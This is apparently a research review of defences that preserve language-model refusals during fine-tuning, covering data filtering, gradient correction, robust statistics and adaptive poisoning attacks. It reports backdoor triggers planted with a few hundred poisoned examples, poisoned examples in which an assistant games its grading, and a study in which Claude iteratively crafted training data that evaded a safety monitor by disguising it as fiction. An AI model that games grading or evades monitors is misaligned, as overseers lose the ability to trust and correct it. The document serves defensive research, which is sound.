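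| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The abstract's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. On Qwen the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%, and on the two other small models it fell by 7 to 8 points. The relative drop was larger on the 8B model, at 40%, but the absolute drop was less than five points, and removing random examples lowered the rate by two points. The success rate of a second jailbreak, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell by 3 to 7 points across the four models.

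These gains are useful but modest, and the models lost little ability. On the 8B model, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.5% on GSM8K maths and rose from 29.3% to 31.6% on a harder version of MMLU. Most differences on the small models were within a few points. The models did not become safer by refusing everything. The share of harmless requests they refused fell slightly on three models and rose by less than two points on Olmo, though it was still between 51% and 67% after filtering.

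On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 20% of the data lowered the jailbreak success rate to 30.3%, but with 40% removed the rate rose back to 39.0%. This may be because the filter also discards refusals. At the 20% setting, it removed about 40% of the examples in two of Tulu 3's sources of safety data, including plain refusals of criminal requests. The score compares examples only with unsafe answers, and a refusal may resemble an unsafe answer because both respond to the same kind of request. As with trimming, known safety examples should be exempt from the filter.

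### Other ways to rank examples

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, whose score ordered bands of ordinary data much better than gradient length did, compares each example with the results of whole training runs. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 3,000 harmful examples and trained another to prefer safe answers, using 10,000 preference pairs. The changes in the two copies' parameters give a danger direction and a safety direction, respectively. An example's score is the cosine similarity between its update and the danger direction, minus the cosine similarity between its update and the safety direction, summed over the parts of the network.

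The danger direction accounts for most of the gap in ASR between the top and bottom bands. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the gap was 69 points with both directions, 65 with the danger direction alone, and 21 with the safety direction alone. The scores also transferred between models, so scores from a small model can be used to rank data for a larger one. With examples ranked by Qwen3-8B scores, Qwen3-32B had an ASR of 28.9% after fine-tuning on the top band and 2.0% after fine-tuning on the bottom band. Transfer to Llama-3.1-8B was weaker, since even the bottom band gave an ASR of 28.0%.

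In the same tests, a simpler reference, a reward model that scored each example from its text alone, produced an average gap of 44 points between the top and bottom bands, compared with 50 for the gradient score. It ordered all five bands correctly in only one case out of six, but a provider who wants to drop only the worst examples may not need the exact order.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) doesn't use gradients for scoring at all. It represents each example by the aligned model's internal activations and gives it a weight. The weights minimise

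(1 − λ) · distance to safe data − λ · distance to harmful data

where each distance is the least total movement needed to turn the weighted user data into the reference data, and λ is 0.5. The safe reference was 50 trusted examples of the user's own task, and the harmful one was 5,000 examples from BeaverTails. Training then used the 80% of examples with the highest weights.

When 10% of the examples in a general instruction dataset were harmful, using both references lowered a judge's harm score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.426 to 0.197, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.224 with only the safe reference and 0.441 with only the harmful one, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the protection therefore came from the safe reference, which consisted of 50 checked examples of the task. Replacing these with safe examples from a general dataset raised the score to 0.543. A provider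 may get more protection from carefully reading 50 of the customer's examples than from collecting thousands of harmful ones.

### Correcting each training step

Filtering has to keep or drop a whole example, even if most of what it teaches is useful. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, keep all the data and change the update. At each step they compute g_user, the average gradient on the user's batch, and g_align, the gradient of a loss that measures how far the model has moved from the aligned model on a small safety set. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, a step that helps the user's task harms safety. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

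g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

For example, if g_align is (1, 0) and g_user is (−0.3, 2), the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The correction removes the first component, which opposed g_align, and the model still learns from the second. SafeGrad then adds g_align, so each step also moves the model back towards its original behaviour on the safety set.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that Gemma-3-4B answered unsafely after training on 1,000 examples, a mixture of sentiment classification and harmful answers. Both defences used 100 safety examples.

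| Harmful share | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

SafeGrad averaged 93.7% accuracy on the sentiment task, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. It used almost four times as much memory and time, measured together, partly because it also has to run the aligned model. Comparing the model's full output probabilities with the aligned model's justified some of this overhead. With only ten safety examples, that comparison left 4.6% of answers unsafe, compared with 31.5% when the safety loss only rewarded the written refusals.

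The projection may do little for harmless data. When the user's data contained no harmful examples, the two gradients had a cosine of 0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove. Any protection on such data would have to come mainly from adding g_align. The cosine fell to −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. Because AdamW rescales the gradient, the final update also may not stay at right angles to g_align.

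### Protecting the worst cases

Robust statistics should be used on the training examples but not on the safety tests, where the extreme values they ignore may be what matters. Suppose fine-tuning raises the loss on 5 out of 100 safe answers by 10 each and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The average rise is 0.5, the same as if the loss on every answer had risen by 0.5. The median rise is zero, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the top 5%.

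Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples that get much worse. If Δᵢ is the rise in loss on safe answer i since the start of fine-tuning, the constraint is

share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ α

They set τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so no more than 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. A simple count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a stricter condition. With their settings, that condition works out as

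average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This still uses an average, but improvements on some requests can no longer offset damage to others. If the loss on one answer in a hundred rises by 0.5, that is enough to reach the limit. When a training step would exceed the limit, the method removes just enough of the step's harmful component to prevent it, much as SafeGrad does. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

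They compared several defences on data in which half the examples were harmful. Lisa alternates between the user's data and safety data, while Safe LoRA projects the finished update onto directions linked to safety training. Each model first went through extra safety training. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, and its first row gives the result after that stage.

| Method | Unsafe answers after sentiment task | Unsafe answers after maths task | Maths accuracy |
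|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Lisa | 48.9% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| Worst-case constraint | 34.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept safety at its starting level but lost most of the improvement in maths. SafeGrad kept most of that improvement but removed only about half of the safety loss, far less than its own paper reported. The rerun used different models and judges, twice as many training epochs and more harmful data. But SafeGrad also looked weaker when only 5% of the data were harmful. In that case, 37.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 42.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

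It's less clear that the constraint limits harm in the worst answers better than other methods do. After Qwen-3.5-9B was fine-tuned on the sentiment task with the constraint, one answer in ten had a harm probability of at least 0.84, compared with 0.78 before fine-tuning and 0.77 with Safe LoRA.

### Mixing in refusals

A simpler alternative to all these methods is to add refusals of harmful requests to the training data, which requires no per-example gradients or second model. Its results vary widely. In Hu and colleagues' tests, adding 100 safety examples cut the ASR from 16% to zero on the red-team conversations and from 75% to 8% on the identity examples, but only from 98% to 93% on the openly harmful answers. In the push-pull experiments, adding safety examples hardly helped on general instructions, lowering the harm score on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.426 to 0.416.

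The ratio of safety examples to harmful ones can't explain all of this. Hu and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both tested 100 of each, but the unsafe share was 93% in the first test and 16.7% in the second. The two tests used different models, harmful data and judges. Hu and colleagues also trained at ten times the learning rate of Yi and colleagues, and the effect of that difference is worth checking before concluding that added refusals don't work.

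Lisa uses the same kind of data in a more complicated way, but it was not reliably better than simple mixing. Averaged over the shares of harmful data that Yi and colleagues tested, Lisa left 8.2% of answers unsafe after maths training, compared with 20.9% for simple mixing. After sentiment training, it left 32.8% unsafe, compared with 22.8%. Guan and colleagues report that most existing defences failed against the harmless-looking outliers they selected, so a defence that works against openly harmful data may not protect against those examples.

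When only a small share of the fine-tuning data is harmful, mixing in refusals is still the sensible method to test first. It matched SafeGrad at 5% harmful data and takes far less compute.

### What the reference leaves out

A generic estimator needs only the training data and a few settings, but the methods above also need a safety reference. Each can fail where its reference is wrong or incomplete.

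| Method | Reference used in the tests | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| GradShield | One harmful request, two opening words and a safety test | A gradient for each example and at least one more training run |
| SafeTulu | 43,469 unsafe answers | Compressed gradients from a small model |
| Parameter-drift score | Harmful examples and preference pairs | Two reference training runs and a gradient for each example |
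| Push-pull weighting | 50 trusted task examples and 5,000 harmful ones | Activations for each example |
| SafeGrad | 100 safety examples and the aligned model | A second gradient at each step |
| Worst-case constraint | 5,000 safe answers and their starting losses | A second gradient at each step |
| Mixed-in refusals | About 100 refusals | Almost none |

Antibody, TOSS and PACT have similar needs: a generic refusal, a model trained on harmful answers and a list of safety tokens, respectively.

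The score measures only damage along its reference direction, so an example whose gradient is at right angles to ∇S scores zero, however much harm it does in other ways. GradShield uses two words to measure whether a model refuses, so an example that teaches the model to give subtly bad medical advice might score close to zero. Hu and colleagues exclude hidden triggers and coded text from their claims for a related reason. A model can pass the safety test and still misbehave when given the trigger or the code.

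*Follow the Gradient* shows that these scores can depend heavily on which model is used to compute them. Training a model to write insecure code can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers scored insecure and secure code by its similarity to harmful answers from a model misaligned in this way. Insecure code got the higher score in 86.5% of pairs with the misaligned version of Mistral Small, but in only 43.1% with the original Mistral, which is worse than guessing. A filter that scored the data before training would therefore have missed the danger, even with the right harmful answers as its reference.

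The starting model can also be a bad reference. When Hu and colleagues computed scores with a model already trained on harmful data, GradShield stopped separating harmful examples from harmless ones. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the preliminary safety training raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of unsafe answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. Their constraint then kept the share at about that level, as designed. Providers should measure the reference model's safety before using any method that tries to preserve it.

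### Using both kinds of method

Filtering and clipping have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense when the reference may be incomplete and the data may contain a few extreme examples. The provider would first drop the examples that score as harmful, then clip the gradients of the rest. Clipping can't detect a kind of harm that the reference missed, but it limits how much any one missed example can change the model. No published study appears to have tested this combination on refusals.

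Robust statistics can also improve the filter. Harmful examples easily distort a cut-off set two standard deviations above the mean, because they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose harmless scores average 0, harmful scores average 10, both have a standard deviation of 1, and 20% of the examples are harmful. All the scores together then have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 4.1, so the cut-off is 10.2 and misses about 60% of the harmful examples. GradShield would probably avoid this by fitting two groups. Another solution is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median. This lowers the cut-off to about 3.1, which catches practically all the harmful examples and drops about one harmless example in a thousand.

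Neither step addresses generic drift, which still requires a method that acts on the whole update, such as adding refusal examples or using a safety gradient at each training step.

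## When someone chooses the data to defeat the estimator

Nearly all the harmful data in the tests described so far came from public datasets or from rankings made without regard to the defence. An attacker who knows the training procedure can instead pick examples that it will accept. This is called adaptive selection. There may be no published experiment measuring refusals after an attacker adapted to trimming, per-example clipping or robust aggregation. The evidence comes from theory, older attacks on simple classifiers and recent work on poisoned language models, so most of what follows about refusals is inference.

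### The game

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes data poisoning as a game between an attacker and a trainer. The game starts with n clean examples drawn at random. The attacker, who knows those examples and the training procedure, adds εn more. The trainer then trains a model on the examples that the procedure accepts, and the attacker wants that model to perform as badly as possible. If the target were the model's refusals, the attacker would try to maximize the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning.

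The statistical guarantees below apply only when the attacker controls a minority of the data, for example as one of several suppliers. A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies the whole dataset, so there may be no majority of clean data for an estimator to recover.

### What the error bound promises

No estimator can recover the true average gradient exactly from contaminated data. Suppose that, for one parameter, 99% of the examples have a gradient of 0 and 1% have a gradient of 10. The true average is 0.1 if every example is genuine, but 0 if an attacker planted the 1%. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimator is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. Knowing that the genuine gradients have a standard deviation σ of at most 1 doesn't help, because both cases satisfy that condition. The same argument for any contamination fraction ε gives the σ√ε limit on robust estimators.

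*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) describes an efficient estimator that nearly reaches this limit. With n examples and d parameters, its error is at most of the order of

σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) + σ√(d/n)

The table gives the first term, leaving out constant factors.

| Contamination fraction | Error in the average gradient |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10σ |
| 5% | 0.24σ |
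| 10% | 0.35σ |
| 20% | 0.58σ |
| 30% | 0.87σ |
| 40% | 1.41σ |
| 49% | 4.95σ |

The error grows fastest when the contaminated fraction is near zero or near one half. It approaches infinity near one half, which is the breakdown point. Near zero, even a little contamination causes a large error, so a filter that removes nine-tenths of the bad examples from a dataset with 10% contamination lowers the bound only from 0.35σ to about 0.11σ. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the unavoidable error is much smaller, of the order of εσ, if the clean data follow a normal distribution. A developer should not assume that they do, because fine-tuning gradients can include extreme values.

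The second term is a bigger problem in practice. With 20 million LoRA parameters and 10,000 examples, it is 45σ, hundreds of times larger than the first term at 1% contamination. An ordinary average of clean data can have a total error as large, but it usually spreads that error thinly over millions of directions. The robust estimator's bound limits only the total error, so it does not rule out an error concentrated along the unsafe direction.

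Even if the second term were negligible, the bound would cover the gradient at only one step. Suppose clean examples push along the unsafe direction by 0.03 on average and σ is 0.2. At 5% contamination, an attacker could add about 0.047 to that push, more than doubling it. The attacker can also aim to add it in the same direction at every step. Over 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a consistent push of 0.047 would move the parameters by 47η, while random errors of the same size would largely cancel and move them by only about 1.5η.

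Small batches loosen the bound further. If 5% of the data are bad and each batch has 20 examples, about a quarter of the batches contain at least two bad examples, a contamination rate of 10% or more.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) turned this theory into a full training method. It trains a model, applies a spectral filter like DnC's to the examples' gradients, and trains again on the examples that remain. With enough data, the method has at least a 90% chance of ending at parameters where the gradient of the true average loss has norm at most on the order of σ√ε, plus whatever error ordinary training leaves.

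The guarantee extends to neural networks, but it concerns the task loss, which does not measure refusals. A model that refuses harmful requests and one that complies with them can satisfy the guarantee equally well, even when none of the data is contaminated. A proof of this kind therefore cannot by itself show that fine-tuning preserves safety.

### Certified defences and the attacks that followed

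Steinhardt, Koh and Liang tried to bound the damage from every possible attack, rather than testing a defence against a few known ones. They considered a trainer who discards outliers and then fits a simple classifier. If the clean loss is the average loss on clean data, then approximately

worst loss after any attack ≤ min over θ of [clean loss + ε × highest loss on any example the filter accepts]

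The bound is small when some parameters θ fit the clean data well and do not do too badly on any data that could pass the filter. The bound relies on the training data resembling the test data, and on the filter removing little that matters from the clean data.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" certified a test error of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, even with three poisoned examples for every ten clean ones. Film reviews were much harder to protect. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 23%, because text has many irrelevant features that an attacker can exploit. Fine-tuning data for a language model presumably give an attacker even more to exploit.

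The 7% figure also applies only to a filter given the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and the error on the digits rose to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify this version of the filter when at most 5% of the data was poisoned. For fine-tuning, this is a reason to set clipping thresholds and cut-offs using data that the supplier cannot influence.

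Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to get past five common outlier filters, including one that discards examples with high loss. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, and the sentiment classifier's from 12% to 29%. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters had failed against them. Testing a defence only against existing attacks therefore doesn't show that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

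Two of their findings are directly relevant to trimming: poisoned examples need not have a high loss under the resulting model, and examples that look normal individually can do serious damage together. They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one example can move the model, sometimes made the attack more effective, because the model could no longer fit the small poisoned group well enough to contain the damage.

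Diakonikolas and colleagues used these attacks to test Sever. With 1% of the spam data corrupted, its error was 7.4%, which was lower than the 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier detectors but more than double the 3% on clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also treats filters that look for distant points as easy to break. All these results are for classifiers, and none measure refusals.

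### When a smaller contaminated share is no safer

Recent experiments on language models do not support a general rule that adding clean data makes a dataset safer, although the bounds above shrink as ε falls, which suggests such a rule.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

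They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse an equal number that didn't. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 ordinary examples or 100,000. If 100 examples were poisoned, they would make up about 8% of the smaller dataset and 0.1% of the larger one. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the problem.

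This doesn't contradict the theory. Suppose k of n examples are bad, and training makes one pass through the data in batches of B. The error bound per step is of the order of σ√(k/n), but there are n/B steps, so the total that the bound allows is

ησ√(kn)/B

With k fixed, a hundredfold increase in clean data lowers the limit per step tenfold but raises the limit summed over all steps tenfold. The limit for per-example clipping depends on how many times the bad examples appear, so it does not change with the amount of clean data. This is closer to what Souly and colleagues observed.

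The near-constant number of poisoned examples also makes contamination harder to estimate. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a developer who reads 400 at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of them, and may set the trimming fraction far too low. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, so they did not test whether trimming or clipping would have stopped the backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen an attack. In their poisoned examples, a system prompt asked an assistant to game the way its work was graded, and the assistant did so. After Qwen3-8B was trained only on these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up only a fifth of a dataset of the same size, and the rest were the model's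 own normal answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the figure was 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under the normal prompt.

The effect was larger in a harmless test. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Training on these lists did not make the model answer in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists for other users made it answer in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

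Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the new behaviour, and training mostly links the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task break that link and leave the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

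L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how difficult it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matched clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000.

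The direction of the effect depends on the data. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the matched clean examples lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7% with Alpaca and to 6.0% with maths problems. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a poison. In the German test, the model had to see about 500 poisoned examples before it learnt anything, and it did not learn the behaviour when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they had built themselves, so how often the effect occurs in real datasets is unknown.

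Still, the result weakens the case for vetting a new supplier's data by fine-tuning on it alone and checking that the model stays safe. The same data could plant a backdoor once the developer adds similar examples from elsewhere. Scoring each example separately on the starting model might also miss this danger, although Clarke and colleagues did not test such scores. The developer needs to test the model trained on the final mixture, including with prompts that resemble the training data.

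### Screens under repeated attempts

A screen's detection rate on a fixed set of bad examples is also a poor guide to how well it will stop a supplier who can keep trying. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for training data that could get past a monitor and still make a small model misaligned when it was fine-tuned on that data. The monitor was similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Claude succeeded after enough tries, mostly by disguising the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play.

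Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the game one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. They also did not test a robust estimator. But the monitor checked the content of the data, which clipping and trimming rules do not do, so there is little reason to expect a published rule of that kind to resist the same search any better.

If a harmful dataset has a 1% chance of passing and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. A supplier who learns from each rejection should need fewer attempts.

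### Secrecy, randomness and limits on resubmission

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, because relying on secrecy is poor practice and determined attackers can often work out the details. A provider should likewise assume that its method will become known. Secrecy can still slow an attacker down, so the provider should keep secret the parts that are easy to replace, such as the exact cut-off and the harmful requests in its safety test.

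Limiting resubmissions reduces what a supplier can learn from the provider. A supplier with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only about a 5% chance over five attempts. The limit has to apply to the person or company rather than the account, since new accounts may be free. The limit also does little if the supplier can practise on a copy of the screen. The tests on Qwen showed that at least one score for damaging examples transfers between models, so a close copy may be enough.

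If the cut-off is random, a supplier can't safely place poisoned examples just below it. Sever's theory calls for a cut-off drawn at random between zero and the highest outlier score, so an example with half the highest score has an even chance of removal in each round. But randomness can't beat the σ√ε limit, because the two cases in the example above remain indistinguishable. A supplier who expects to lose half the poisoned examples can also send twice as many. If the provider makes a new random draw each time the same dataset is submitted, a dataset with a 20% chance of passing has a 67% chance of getting through within five tries. The provider can prevent this by reusing the first draw for that dataset.

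Differential privacy randomises the result of training. *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021) shows that a private estimator can still achieve an error of the order of √ε when the variance is bounded, where ε is the fraction of contaminated data, so in principle the added noise need not reduce accuracy much. But the estimator needs at least on the order of d/(κε) examples, where d is the number of parameters and κ is the privacy budget. For 20 million parameters, κ = 1 and 1% contamination, that is about 2 billion examples.

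### Which procedures lose least

The table sets out what a supplier who knows the procedure could still do, and whether anyone has demonstrated it.

| Procedure | What remains possible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed loss | Damage through examples with ordinary losses | Demonstrated on linear classifiers |
| Coordinate-wise median | Small shifts in very many parameters | Theory, and failures in federated tests without adaptation |
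| Spectral filter | Shifts within the normal spread of gradients | Theory, and partial protection of a spam filter |
| Per-example clipping | Many capped gradients that point the same way | Demonstrated on image classifiers, without adaptation to clipping |
| DP-SGD | Damage that grows with the number of poisoned examples | Proof of a limit, which is weak at common privacy budgets |
| Content monitor | Data that pass after enough practice | Demonstrated for one monitor and a small model |

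Trimming probably loses the most protection, because it depends entirely on bad examples having high losses, and a supplier can check those losses in advance with a similar model. Medians are weak because their error can grow with the number of parameters, and Diakonikolas and Kane warn that this happens even when the clean data are normally distributed. Krum's condition limits the number of malicious updates, but not how carefully the attacker designs them.

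Per-example clipping should lose less of its protection, because it can limit a bad example without recognising it. Under plain gradient descent, it caps each example's direct push whatever data the supplier chooses. The supplier's best response is to send more examples, so limiting how many any one source can contribute strengthens clipping. Under AdamW, the cap is no longer proven. Of the methods considered here, only DP-SGD has a guarantee that covers the attack success rate itself, but a privacy budget low enough to make that guarantee useful may ruin the model.

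If the supplier controls the whole dataset, none of these rankings help much. A provider would have to rely on methods that restrict the entire update or compare it with a safety reference, and run a private safety test before release. The supplier could still look for harm that neither the reference nor the test covers, such as a backdoor.

### Suppliers who mean no harm

Most of this section is too pessimistic when the user is well-meaning. Koh and colleagues consider outlier detectors well suited to bad points that arise independently, for instance from noise, but object to relying on them when someone can coordinate the points. A company that accidentally includes some abusive support conversations has not chosen them to have ordinary losses or gradients. Results on naturally occurring data, rather than the worst-case bound, are then a fair guide to what a robust procedure will do.

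A well-meaning user whose dataset fails a safety screen may edit it and resubmit until it passes, which selects for data that the screen cannot judge, much as an attacker would. The provider can reduce this risk by explaining what was wrong with the data instead of returning only a score, and by running the final safety test on requests not used in the screening.

The dilution effect can also arise without an attacker. Clarke and colleagues point out that a developer may train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of those has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, and the clean outputs of the others could teach the new model to show the trait only in that area. A safety test that leaves out that subject would then miss the trait.

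## Measuring the cost and testing a procedure

A robust procedure can reduce utility by using clean data less efficiently, though this loss is usually small and easy to calculate. It can also suppress rare examples that teach something the user needs, which can seriously hurt performance on a few topics while barely changing the average score. Few direct tests on refusals exist, so practitioners will probably have to run their own.

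### Precision lost on clean data

An estimator's statistical efficiency is the variance of the best available estimator divided by its own variance. For normally distributed data the mean is best, and the median's efficiency in large samples is 2/π, or about 64%.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Examples needed to match the mean of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 5% dropped from each end | 97% | 1,026 |
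| Trimmed mean, 10% dropped from each end | 94% | 1,060 |
| Trimmed mean, 25% dropped from each end | 84% | 1,195 |
| Median | 64% | 1,571 |

Even the median's loss of precision is manageable, since increasing the batch size from 64 to about 100 would make up for it. If extreme gradients are common, the median and trimmed mean can be more precise than the mean.

These figures apply to data that are symmetric around their centre. If rare but useful examples skew the gradients, the median is also biased, and more data won't remove the bias.

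### Rare examples that matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why ignoring rare examples can substantially increase a classifier's error. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of item, the i-th most common kind appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a classifier trains on 50,000 draws. About 17% of the draws will be the only example of their kind. Each one the classifier fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error, which is negligible, but a classifier that fits none of them well has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier. With ten equally common classes, the best possible classifier has an error of about 15%.

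When a training set contains only one example of a kind, that kind may be too rare to be worth learning, or it may turn up again. Feldman's main point is that one example is not enough to tell which, so a rule that discards the useless examples will also discard useful ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

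Feldman's argument depends on the learner being unable to infer the answer from the rest of the data. A language model often can, because of what it learned in pretraining. Dropping the only example of a polite reply to a late delivery probably does no harm. But dropping the only example of a company's rule for refunding damaged batteries may leave the model unable to infer the rule, and a trimmed loss would probably drop that example first.

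### Who pays for clipping

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that clipping gradients and adding noise harms small groups most. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Accuracy on the 8s was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone and 77% with both. Accuracy on the 2s, which were still common, fell only from 99% to 98% with both. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping would shrink it more.

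Clipping changes both the length and the direction of a batch's average gradient. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) traced most of the unequal effect to the change in direction. They trained digit classifiers without noise, introducing only one of these errors at a time. Accuracy on the rare digit was 93.5% when only the length changed and 84.1% when only the direction changed. A higher learning rate can make up for shorter steps, but a change in direction keeps steering the model away from fitting the groups whose gradients are clipped most.

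A recommended alternative to clipping is to scale every gradient by the same factor, which preserves the direction of their average. This would not make training robust, because an outlier would keep its full share of the average. Clipping changes the direction of the average, which is how it both protects against outliers and harms rare groups.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that private training affected groups unequally on some datasets and measures but not others. Tuning the training settings specifically for private training often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but did not reliably remove the gap. They also cite earlier work in which a larger group suffered more because its gradients were longer. Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers trained with noise, so it gives reason to check for unequal effects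 in fine-tuning but does not predict their size.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a bound that shows which groups are most exposed. For a simple image network, one term in the bound on a group's test loss does not depend on the noise and is proportional to

1 / (√n · γ · Λ)

where n is the number of training examples, γ is the group's share of them, and Λ is the factor by which clipping scales the group's gradients. If a group makes up 1% of the data and clipping shrinks its gradients to a tenth, this term is 100 times as large as for a group with 10% of the data and unclipped gradients. The actual loss may be much lower than the bound.

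Rare topics need separate scores. If a topic makes up 2% of the test and its accuracy falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points. Rare topics also need extra test questions, because an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 16 points with ten questions and 3.5 points with 200.

### Does safety have to cost capability?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning. One adds a safety term to the objective:

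task loss + λ × loss on safety data

Define a gap as the amount by which a loss exceeds its lowest possible value. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety gap is at most of the order of 1/λ, plus terms that grow as the available safety data differ from the data used in the original alignment. The task gap is at most

λ × Σₓ D(x) · KL(x)

where the sum covers prompts that appear in both datasets, D(x) is how often prompt x appears in the safety data, and KL(x) measures how differently the two datasets answer it. A larger λ therefore tightens one bound and loosens the other.

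If the datasets share no prompts, the bound on the task gap is zero, so preserving safety does not reduce task performance. This result depends on strong assumptions: log-probabilities are bounded, the model can reproduce the answers in each dataset exactly, and training finds the best solution. In practice, training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to other kinds. The lists and maths problems that He and colleagues tested share no prompts with harmful requests, but training on them still weakened refusals.

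The other approach keeps the parameters within a distance r of the aligned model. The bounds are then

safety gap ≤ starting safety gap + L·r

task gap ≤ starting task gap − ‖g‖² / (2M)

Here g is the gradient of the task loss at the start. The constants L and M come from smoothness assumptions. L limits how fast the safety loss can change within distance r, and M limits the curvature of the task loss. The bound on the task gap fails when r is tiny, because the model can't move far enough to improve much on the task. The bound holds when r is at least ‖g‖/M.

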